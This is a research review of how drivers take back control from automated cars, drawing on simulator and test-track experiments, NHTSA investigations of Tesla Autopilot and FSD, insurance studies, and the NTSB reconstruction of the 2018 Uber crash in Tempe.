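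| Time budget | Drivers who have not yet acted when it ends | Drivers with less than 4 seconds left for the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 8% | 76% |
| 10 seconds | 1% | 16% |
| 15 seconds | less than 0.1% | 0.6% |

Ten seconds also appears in technical rules. On these assumptions, it is enough for nearly everyone to start acting, but about one driver in six has less than four seconds left. Reducing that share to one in 100 would take a time budget of about 14.3 seconds, or some 475 metres at 120 km/h.

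The assumption about urgency matters most. The older drivers who had been reading were in a low-urgency test, where they either faced no collision or had at least 15 seconds to spare. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a finding that median takeover times are 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure. These drivers would therefore probably have taken over faster with ten seconds and a visible hazard.

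Körber's experiment, which tested urgent takeovers, gives a lower estimate. Older drivers having a phone conversation in heavy traffic took 3.56 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.10. By the same calculation, about 3 per cent of them would fall short of a four-second buffer with a ten-second budget. This estimate may be too low for drivers who are reading, since a conversation leaves the eyes and hands free.

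The choice of curve matters mainly for the slowest drivers. If the times followed a symmetrical normal distribution instead of a log-normal one, 18 per cent of the older drivers who had been reading would need more than six seconds, close to the 16 per cent in the table. But only 0.1 per cent would need more than ten seconds, about a twelfth of the log-normal estimate. A small experiment can't show which curve is right for times that long.

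A driver with less than four seconds left will not necessarily crash. Gold's drivers with five seconds' warning had 2.9 seconds left on average, and a smooth lane change was still physically possible. But the calculation uses the same buffer for every driver. Liang and colleagues expect drivers who take over slowly to need a longer buffer too, because difficult situations and tiredness tend to slow both the decision and the manoeuvre.

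## Test-track and road experiments with real cars

The worked example with slow drivers assumed that everyone acts as soon as they can, but drivers may hold back because they expect the car to deal with the hazard. Researchers at Volvo Cars examined this possibility with real cars on a track near Gothenburg.

### Drivers who watched the hazard and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, report three experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver spent 30 minutes supervising a car that steered and controlled its speed almost faultlessly while following another vehicle. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation did not react, so the driver had to brake or steer.

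Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still crashed into the object while looking at it. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 19 and 39 per cent.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch, in which the driver expects the car to handle something it can't. On this reading, the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act. A driver who is short of time knows they must act but can't finish soon enough. Seeing the hazard earlier should help that driver, but one with the wrong expectation may watch it for longer without acting.

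Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reanalysed the videos of the same 76 drivers from the second and third experiments. Their paper adds detail about how the crashes happened but is not a replication.

Before the drive, 16 of these drivers received written instructions and the other 60 received classroom training. The experimenters emphasised the system's limits and said that the driver would have to handle objects in the lane.

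The object first came into view over a crest, about 11 seconds before the car would reach it. The vehicle in front hid it from about 8 seconds, began to move aside at about 3.5 seconds, and fully revealed it at about 2.5 seconds. At 70 km/h, hard braking at 8 metres per second squared stops a car in about 24 metres. A driver who first noticed the object when it was fully visible therefore had about 1.3 seconds before braking alone would be too late. That is little time, but a driver who was already watching the road could also steer around the object.

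When interviewed afterwards, 95 per cent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Comparing the two objects provides evidence that doesn't depend on the drivers' memory. In the third experiment, drivers showed surprise a median of 8.5 seconds before reaching the stationary car and 6.5 seconds before reaching the bag. If lack of time had caused most of the crashes, the extra two seconds should have made drivers less likely to hit the car. But across both experiments, 8 of the 30 drivers who met the car hit it (27 per cent), as did 13 of the 46 who met the bag (28 per cent). The groups are too small to rule out some benefit from the extra time, but the result favours Victor and colleagues' explanation.

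### Late responses and high trust

Pipkorn and colleagues noted when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. The drivers who crashed were generally later to show surprise, touch the wheel and steer. By the moment of impact, a third had not put their hands on the wheel, about half had not started to steer, and none had braked. Every driver who avoided the object had started steering at least a second before reaching it.

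Afterwards, the drivers rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the situation. All 21 who crashed reported high trust. The times in the table are medians, and drivers who never acted are counted as acting when they reached the object.

| | Low trust (26 drivers) | High trust (46 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.3 seconds before the object | 7.6 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel, if previously off | 2.4 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
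| Start of steering | 1.9 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Drivers who braked | 4 | 1 |
| Drivers who crashed | 0 | 21 |

The two groups showed surprise at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers then waited longer to act. This fits the predictive account of driving if those drivers were waiting for the car to act.

However, the drivers gave their ratings after they had hit or avoided the object. Someone who has just driven into a stationary car may explain the crash by saying they trusted the system. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. They also cite a simulator experiment in which Körber, Baseler and Bengler manipulated trust and found more collisions when trust was high. That result makes a causal link more plausible.

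High trust can't fully explain the crashes, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. These 25 tended to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Attention may also have mattered. Just before the object came into view, the drivers who later crashed were looking at the road about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the others.

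*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) examines how 54 drivers from the Volvo experiments behaved throughout the half-hour. Pipkorn and colleagues report that about 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. Drivers who responded slowly to the reminders, or whose gaze was unusually fixed on the centre of the road, were also more likely to crash. Although the drivers who crashed were looking at the object at the end, some had probably not been following the situation closely before then. Trust may have caused both the inattention and the late response.

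Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference to the crash rate. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, as did 12 of the 46 without it. But the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 17 percentage points to an increase of 25. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that holding the wheel may help with other failures, such as the car steering the wrong way.

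### A request before the hazard appears

In a later experiment, the car issued a takeover request before the driver needed to avoid anything. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, staged the same scene, but always with an inflatable car as the obstacle. A hidden driver in the back seat imitated a system that needed no supervision, so participants could read or use their phones. After 30 minutes, the request came 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. Even the 9-second request came about six seconds before the vehicle ahead moved aside.

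A third group steered for themselves with adaptive cruise control on, and received no warning.

| | Cruise control | Request at 9 seconds | Request at 18 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Mean time from request to hands on wheel | – | 2.7 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Mean time from request to switching off automation | – | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Drivers who reported seeing the obstacle before the vehicle ahead moved | 15 | 6 | 12 |
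| Mean start of steering, before reaching the obstacle | 2.8 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Drivers who received the earlier request prepared at about the same pace as the others, so they had more time to look around. Of the 33 drivers who received a request, 32 said they had understood that they needed to act.

The cruise-control group also avoided the obstacle, without a takeover request, so the request alone may not explain why the drivers who received one didn't crash. If the cruise-control group had crashed at the same rate as the drivers supervising automation, about four of the 15 would have hit the obstacle, and the chance of none doing so would have been under 1 per cent. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that these drivers had no reason to expect the car to steer around the obstacle, because they had been steering all along. A takeover request may work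 similarly. After drivers had switched off the automation, a voice told them to drive the car, so they knew they were responsible.

This explanation is plausible, but it depends on comparing separate experiments with different participants and instructions. Nobody randomly assigned drivers to either supervised automation or a system that issued requests. A more direct test would give some drivers of the supervised car a warning and leave everything else unchanged.

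The request also depends on the car identifying the hazard in time. At 70 km/h, it must identify an obstacle 175 metres away to give nine seconds' warning, or 350 metres away to give 18 seconds, even if another vehicle blocks the view. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that other vehicles could pass on the information. But the drivers who crashed in the earlier experiments hit objects that the automation had supposedly failed to detect, so it could not have issued a request.

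Nine seconds may not have been enough for every driver. Three of the 16 drivers who got the earlier request took at least ten seconds to switch off the automation. One had her feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook, and the other two failed to press the buttons properly the first time. Pipkorn and colleagues think that these three would probably have responded too late, or even crashed, if they had been in the nine-second group.

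### Roadworks and ordinary traffic

Two other experiments tested takeovers in less urgent conditions. In one, *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), 17 drivers played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself. They received a takeover request 5 to 7 seconds before the vehicle ahead revealed a simulated roadworks zone, which they had to steer through without hitting the cones. None crashed after 4.5 or 14 minutes of automation. They started steering at a similar time to when they drove manually, or earlier, although their speeds and accelerations were slightly higher. But they had already driven through the zone twice manually, so the result is weak evidence about how drivers handle unfamiliar hazards.

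Pipkorn's doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022), describes a test with 30 drivers on public roads in Sweden. Each driver received four takeover requests during a drive of about an hour and switched off the automation within ten seconds every time. However, their attention to the road did not return to its level in manual driving until about 15 seconds after the request. After 72 per cent of the requests, drivers looked first at the instrument display. Some switched off the automation before looking at the road.

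This agrees with the simulator finding that drivers can be physically ready before they understand the situation. The test also shows that a takeover request can draw drivers' eyes away from the road. Pipkorn notes that this may depend on where the message appears. In her test, it appeared on the instrument display.

### When training does not match the car

If wrong expectations cause crashes, better training might correct those expectations. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested how training affected 96 people in Virginia for the US road-safety regulator. They modified an Infiniti Q50 so that its steering assistance could be set to high or low capability. Some drivers received training that matched the system they would use, while others learned to expect more or less than it could do.

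The participants drove on public roads, then completed 12 trials on a test track while texting, watching a video or doing no other task. In the seventh trial, the car either drifted out of its lane or came up behind a slow vehicle that had been out of view.

Drivers whose training led them to expect a highly capable system were more likely to take their hands off the wheel on public roads, regardless of how capable the system actually was. The same was true just before the surprise event. Their training therefore still affected their behaviour after they had experienced the car.

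Neither training nor capability had a detectable effect on how quickly drivers responded to the surprise, but this is only weak evidence that they make no difference, because each combination of training, capability and event included only about 12 drivers. Many of the Volvo drivers expected the car to act even though their training had been accurate and explicit. The two studies suggest that it is easier to raise drivers' expectations through training than to keep them low once a car has performed well for half an hour.

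When the slow vehicle appeared, several drivers in Russell and colleagues' study left the braking to the cruise control. This may have been reasonable, since cruise control is designed to respond to vehicles ahead. But until the car fails to brake, a driver who correctly relies on it behaves the same way as one who is about to crash.

After the surprise, drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, but their reported trust did not fall significantly. This mismatch is another reason not to rely too heavily on the trust ratings in the Volvo experiments.

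Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson also studied drivers' expectations on public roads, using a car that imitated both Level 2 and Level 3 automation. They argue that misuse of these systems is more than a problem of interface design.

### Comparing real cars with simulators

In both settings, drivers supervising automation tend to respond late when it gives no warning, and this is the clearest agreement between the two. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers using hands-off automation began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision. Bianchi Piccinini's team found a similar delay with adaptive cruise control.

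Handheld tasks also slowed takeovers in both settings. In the public-road test, drivers looking at another activity when the request came were generally slower at every stage than those looking at the road.

The simulator and track results differ more on how roughly people drive after a takeover request. In the motorway simulator experiment by Gold's group, drivers who had been using automation reached two to three times the acceleration of manual drivers. On the Volvo track, drivers with nine seconds' warning reached about 1.2 times the acceleration of the cruise-control group.

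However, this difference may come from the test conditions rather than the simulator. Gold's drivers were travelling at 120 km/h, compared with 70 km/h for the Volvo drivers. They had five or seven seconds' warning and could see the hazard as soon as the request sounded, so they had to reach for the wheel while approaching the hazard, whereas the Volvo drivers could get ready first. Pipkorn and colleagues argue in *It's about time!* that the lack of this preparation time may account for much of the harm that simulator studies attribute to automation.

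Timing may not be the whole explanation, since Gold's drivers were rougher than manual drivers even with about the same time left to manoeuvre. Pipkorn proposes running the same experiment on a track and in a simulator, which would separate the effect of the setting from that of the timing.

The track experiment also casts doubt on the rule that drivers take longer when they have more time. At the rate in McDonald and colleagues' review, 0.27 seconds for each extra second of warning, the 18-second group would have taken about 2.4 seconds longer than the nine-second group to switch off the automation. They took about 0.6 seconds longer, and that difference is uncertain. In most simulator experiments, steering or braking switches off the automation, so a driver can wait until the hazard requires a response. The Volvo drivers had to press two buttons before they could drive, and they had no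 visible emergency to wait for.

Like Zhang and colleagues, Pipkorn (2020) in *The automation effect* considers simulators more reliable for showing the direction of an effect than its size. The Volvo results broadly fit this view, but they also show that the order in which the request and the hazard appear can matter as much as whether the car is real.

### What a staged hazard leaves out

The 28 per cent crash rate applies to drivers who have already met a hazard that the automation will miss. The chance of crashing on a journey also depends on how often such hazards occur. Repeating the scene with thousands of drivers would make the 28 per cent more precise but would not show how often drivers meet these hazards.

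Safety precautions also make the hazard less convincing. There was no other traffic on the track, the stationary car was inflatable, and a safety driver and an experimenter sat in the back. Some participants may have assumed that nobody would let them get hurt, or that hitting a garbage bag would do little damage. But the cruise-control drivers also knew they were in an experiment, and all of them avoided the inflatable car, so doubts about the danger probably don't explain most of the crashes.

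Public roads provide real traffic, but researchers can't ethically put a dangerous obstacle in front of an unsuspecting driver there. Pipkorn's road test therefore shows how people respond to a request, but not how well they would have dealt with a sudden hazard afterwards. All the participants in her thesis, including the 76 in the supervised-driving experiments, were Volvo employees. Although none worked on automated driving, they may have trusted the company's cars more than other drivers would.

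A single half-hour drive can't show how trust develops over months. The supervised car performed almost perfectly until the obstacle appeared. Someone who owns a less reliable car may see it make small mistakes every day and learn to watch it, but an owner who has driven for a year without a serious failure may trust the car more than anyone did after 30 minutes on the track.

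## Records of automated cars in everyday use

Crash reports, insurance claims and surveys provide information about automated cars that owners have driven for months. These records cover far more driving than any experiment, but nobody controls the conditions. They also come mostly from Level 2 cars, whose drivers are supposed to watch the road even when the automation is on.

### The Autopilot crash files

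Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines automatic steering with cruise control that responds to traffic. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly on during or shortly before the crash. It published the results in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

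Of the 956 crashes, NHTSA set aside 165 because another vehicle was at fault, 131 because it couldn't classify them, and 81 because they were unrelated to Autopilot or the system was not fully on. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

NHTSA studied 143 of the frontal crashes in the most detail. For 109 of them, it had enough data to work out how long before the impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

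| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

A car travelling at 113 km/h (70 mph) needs about 61 metres to stop under hard braking, a distance it covers in about two seconds at that speed. To avoid a stationary object by braking alone, the driver must therefore start braking about two seconds before the car would reach it. If all the crashes had been like this, 59 of the 109 drivers would have had at least three seconds to notice the hazard and decide to brake, and the 42 in the next group would have had less than three seconds. The last eight would have been unable to stop in time, though NHTSA points out that an attentive driver could still have made such a crash less severe.

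NHTSA also established how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82 per cent, the driver braked less than one second before the impact or not at all, and in 78 per cent the same was true of steering. At least 60 per cent of the drivers therefore did neither before the last second. NHTSA doesn't report how many of the drivers with the most time responded late. But if the 135 incidents are all among the 143 closely studied crashes, at least 27 of the 59 drivers with five seconds or more braked in the last second or not at all, and the true number is probably higher.

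Most of these drivers seem to have had seconds to react and not used them, but it is harder to say why. NHTSA concluded that they were not sufficiently engaged in driving, even though they met Tesla's criteria for engagement at the time. NHTSA is probably right about many of them, but late braking doesn't prove that a driver was looking elsewhere. More than a quarter of the drivers on the Volvo track hit an object they were looking at, and NHTSA's summary gives no figures for where the Tesla drivers were looking. Some hazards may also have been visible before they were recognisably dangerous, such as a lorry that waits at a junction and then pulls out.

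In 55 other crashes in NHTSA's detailed analysis, the driver apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. In 43 of these cases, the car crashed less than five seconds later. In another 53 crashes, the car lost its grip, generally on a wet road, and usually left its lane almost immediately, so even an attentive driver would have had little time to intervene.

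NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to steer, and switched off its own steering if they persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed steering by themselves. NHTSA argued that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in driving, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged them to trust the system too much.

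### Interventions that leave no record

The 82 per cent figure covers only crashes, so it does not give the chance that a driver will fail to intervene. Suppose Autopilot fails to respond to 1,000 obstacles. Whether drivers avoid 990 of them, leaving ten crashes in the files, or only 500, leaving 500 crashes, the share with late braking or none may be much the same. NHTSA's analysis also has no comparison group of crashes in manual driving, where many drivers presumably brake late too.

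Drivers of Level 2 cars take over often, about 45 times each on average in Wang and Zhou's naturalistic study. But they probably made many of those takeovers out of preference or caution. Researchers can't calculate how often drivers fail from a count of takeovers, because they would need to know how many times a driver had to act to prevent a crash.

The crash files give better evidence of whether drivers lacked time. If most drivers were attentive but ran out of time, the crashes should be concentrated among hazards visible only briefly, because those are the hardest to avoid. Only 7 per cent of the hazards were visible for less than two seconds. This is evidence against lack of time as the main cause, unless such hazards are rare on the roads where people use Autopilot.

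Even the number of crashes is uncertain. Teslas send crash data to the company over the mobile network, mostly when an airbag or similar device fires. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police, and it uncovered Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data had missed. But most of the other manufacturers it questioned rely mainly on customers to report crashes and may miss even more, so a higher count for Tesla doesn't establish that its cars crash at a higher rate.

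A rate also requires the distance driven. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senators Markey and Blumenthal objected that the federal crash-reporting order doesn't require manufacturers to disclose mileage or the number of cars in use (Senator Markey's office, 2026). *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, also concludes that federal monitoring of automated vehicles needs improvement.

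Tesla publishes its own crash comparisons. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has used a chart to claim 85 per cent fewer crashes with the company's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). In their letter, which draws on a Reuters investigation, the senators argue that Tesla compared its crashes in which an airbag deployed with a national count of crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. The national count includes many milder crashes, so the comparison favours Tesla. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older and has fewer safety features.

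The letter also criticises how Tesla decides which crashes involve FSD. Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on at impact or in the five seconds before, whereas the federal order uses 30 seconds. In Pipkorn's public-road test, drivers' attention did not return to its normal level until about 15 seconds after a takeover request. A crash ten seconds after a takeover could therefore still result from the change of control, but Tesla would not count it. The 30-second window would include it, along with some crashes unrelated to the automation.

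### The recall and later inquiries

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars, conceding that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the five-part remedy included larger attention warnings on two models and a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It also made cars check drivers more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on, and when they approached traffic lights or similar controls away from motorways.

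The fifth part was an optional setting meant to prevent confusion about which functions were on. When it is on, a driver who overrides the steering also switches off the cruise control, and the car slows noticeably. This could help with the accidental overrides, because the driver would feel that the automation had stopped. But the setting was off by default on cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving.

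In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the fix, none with a recorded injury. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of grip, and five involved an accidental override. When NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, the warnings began no earlier than they had before the recall.

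The 20 crashes don't show that the recall failed. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three kinds in the year to August 2023, about 18 a month. Twenty in roughly four months would be a large improvement, but the later count was preliminary and covered only cars with the fix installed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly distance driven with and without Autopilot, and with and without the fix, which would allow a proper comparison.

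Few cars still lack the fix. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) puts the number at about 24,000 of the 2,031,220 cars recalled.

NHTSA has since begun investigating FSD, which also requires constant supervision. One inquiry concerns sun glare, fog and other conditions that impair the cameras. FSD is supposed to detect the impairment and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either didn't detect the impairment or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

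A warning immediately before a crash helps the driver no more than no warning at all. Drivers may also supervise the system less effectively in glare or fog, which can make the vehicle ahead harder to see. The crash count may be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million cars (NHTSA, 2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the step that typically precedes a recall.

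NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened another inquiry, into cars that break traffic laws. Carrier Management (2025) reported that NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six cases, a Tesla went through a red light and hit another vehicle. At least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop, according to the regulator's account, which is reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *2026 Tesla Model 3*. A driver who sees the car stop correctly has good reason to think it has detected the light, and has very little time to react when it pulls away.

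The number of crashes and violations in this inquiry may change. In January 2026, Tesla asked for more time because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to correspondence published by NHTSA (2026).

Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the investigation in July without a recall, partly because it had found little danger to drivers from the braking.

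Tesla had details redacted from the reports on the three most recent fatal crashes, so the public can't tell how long the danger was visible or whether the driver tried to intervene. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two of them, in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports the third.

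### Takeovers by test drivers

Companies developing automated cars have recorded takeovers by their test drivers. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers. The manufacturers' average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in Zhang's meta-analysis of mostly simulator studies.

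The overall average mainly reflects the faster manufacturers. If each manufacturer had counted equally, the average would have been at least 1.40 seconds, so Liang's group must have given more weight to those with more takeovers. The slowest manufacturer accounted for at most about 14 per cent of the takeovers. The wide range between manufacturers is probably more informative than the average, though it could reflect differences in the cars, the drivers or how each company measured time.

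Liang and colleagues treat the gap between 1.14 and 2.72 seconds as evidence that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, but the drivers also differed. A test driver's job is to watch for the car's mistakes, whereas many simulator participants were reading, watching videos or holding a phone when asked to take over. A person already watching the road with their hands near the wheel can skip most of the steps that make a takeover slow.

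Test drivers also get more practice at taking over. In the simulator studies, even one earlier takeover made drivers faster, and a professional may have done hundreds. Test drivers work with unfinished systems, so they have recent experience of failures and little reason to trust the car completely. An owner whose car has worked well for months lacks that experience and has more reason to trust it. The test-driver records therefore show how fast a prepared person can respond, and a manufacturer that used them to set the time budget for ordinary owners would leave many with too little time.

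### What owners do while the car drives

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) surveyed regular users of three Level 2 systems: General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan and Infiniti's ProPILOT Assist, and Tesla's Autopilot. The users said they were more likely to eat, text or do other things unrelated to driving with the system on than when driving unassisted, according to CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*.

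People may not admit to texting at the wheel, but that alone wouldn't explain why they reported more of it with automation. The survey asked drivers to compare their own behaviour with and without automation, so the result can't simply reflect careless people choosing to buy these cars. However, drivers may save such activities for quiet stretches of motorway, where they also tend to use automation, so the survey doesn't prove that automation made them less attentive.

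It also cannot show how much longer they would take to intervene. Eating mainly occupies the hands, while texting occupies the eyes as well. Handheld devices delayed takeovers in the simulator studies, but those drivers had received a takeover request or knew something was about to happen. If a Level 2 car fails without warning while its owner is texting, the owner must first look up and notice the failure.

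### Insurance claims and police reports

Insurance data can show whether cars with partial automation crash less overall, even if nobody knows how often their drivers had to intervene. IIHS (2024) summarises two studies of Nissan and BMW cars, one by its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), and one by IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino.

HLDI found that claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8 per cent lower for Nissan Rogues with forward-collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. Adding adaptive cruise control or the full ProPILOT system brought no further benefit. For BMWs and Minis, these claims were 13 per cent lower with warnings and emergency braking, and 25 per cent lower with adaptive cruise control as well. Adding BMW's partial automation made no further significant difference.

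Partial automation could have an effect that these figures don't show, because insurers don't know whether the system was on during a crash and most owners use it only occasionally. If one claim in ten would otherwise come from the kind of driving in which owners use the system, and the system prevented half of those claims, total claims would fall by only 5 per cent, which would be hard to detect. If the system instead made crashes 50 per cent more likely while it was on, total claims would rise by only 5 per cent, which would be just as hard to detect.

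Cicchino used police reports from 17 states, so she could look only at the types of crash that partial automation might prevent. Rogues with ProPILOT had 62 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. The reduction was 54 per cent for Rogues with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control but no ProPILOT. The front-to-rear crash rate with ProPILOT was therefore about 17 per cent lower than with those features alone. Cars with both ProPILOT and lane-departure prevention had 44 per cent fewer lane-departure crashes than unequipped cars.

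The reduction in crashes may not be due to partial automation. The apparent benefit was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system, as on motorways. Below 37 mph (60 km/h), ProPILOT can't keep the car centred unless there is another vehicle to follow. Cicchino also found that the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark, and that Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good headlights. The headlights, or other differences between the cars and their owners, may therefore explain the reduction. For BMWs, she found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes.

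An older HLDI study of insurance claims for 2014–16 Model S cars is slightly more favourable to Tesla. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Reports Tesla Model S with Advanced Features Have Fewer Physical Damage* (2018) reports that Autopilot was associated with fewer collision claims, which cover damage to the insured person's own car, but not with fewer claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. IIHS's president, David Harkey, nevertheless told Reuters in March 2024 that insurance data showed no reduction in claims from these more advanced systems, according to Claims Journal. That is a fair summary of the Nissan and BMW results, but it leaves out the Tesla result.

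The evidence is much stronger for emergency features such as automatic emergency braking and lane-departure prevention, which leave the driving to the person and act only when danger arises. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes an HLDI study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023, in which newer and larger sets of these features brought greater reductions in insurance claims. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles* (2026) puts the largest reduction at 39 per cent.

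Partial automation reverses these roles, because the machine does the routine work and the person handles the emergency. The contrast in the claims data fits the theory that people are poor at this standby work. But it could also arise because emergency braking is nearly always on, while partial automation is mostly off. The cars in the Nissan and BMW studies are also old, and newer systems may do better.

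### Level 3 cars at the end of 2026

In Germany, manufacturers have been withdrawing Level 3 from their newest luxury cars. Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026), an article from the news agency dpa, reports that Mercedes had offered it in the S-Class and the electric EQS but dropped it from the revised S-Class. BMW had offered it for a time in the 7 Series but dropped it when updating the model. The article suggests that too few customers wanted a system that worked only at lower speeds.

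Both companies are now promoting hands-free Level 2 driving. Mercedes plans to let drivers in Germany and the United States take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h from the end of 2026, in cars that also change lanes by themselves. BMW's newest range offers hands-free driving on selected motorways.

This change could make the driver's task harder, because a Level 2 driver is not guaranteed a request to take over and has less time to respond at higher speeds. At 60 km/h, hard braking must begin about one second before the car would reach a stationary obstacle, and at 130 km/h about 2.3 seconds before.

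The Tesla crash files and the insurance studies cover Level 2 cars, so they can't show how Level 3 owners respond to a takeover request. Even good records from the withdrawn German systems would give only partial evidence. A car that drives itself only in slow traffic will often hand back control because the traffic has sped up. An owner could handle hundreds of such requests well and still have no practice with an obstacle at motorway speed.

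## What accident investigations show

Official investigators can often reconstruct, almost second by second, what an operator saw and tried to do before a crash, using data recorders, cabin cameras and interviews. Crash counts rarely include this detail. Investigators study too few accidents to measure how often operators fail, but they can often tell whether an operator ran out of time, had time but didn't use it, or misread the situation.

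### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo operated by Uber was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 72 km/h. A test operator sat at the wheel, with instructions to watch the road and keep her hands and foot close to the controls. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The NTSB, the US federal board that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last six seconds before the impact.

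| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds off braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
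| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her movement, so it never detected that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. Uber relied on the operator to take over during the pause, but the car didn't alert the operator until the pause had ended.

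The alert came with only 0.2 seconds left, too late for anyone to respond. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control three seconds after the car signalled that the automation was switching off, so she was able to respond to an alert.

The operator's job was to notice hazards without an alert, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact.

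The recorded figures support this. The car could stop in about 22 metres on that road, so hard braking had to begin about 1.1 seconds before impact. An operator who saw the pedestrian when the radar did would have had about 4.5 seconds to notice her and start braking. The pedestrian is visible in the car's video for only two seconds, which would have left an operator 0.9 seconds to do the same. But investigators who went to the site at the same time of night found they could see much better than the video suggests.

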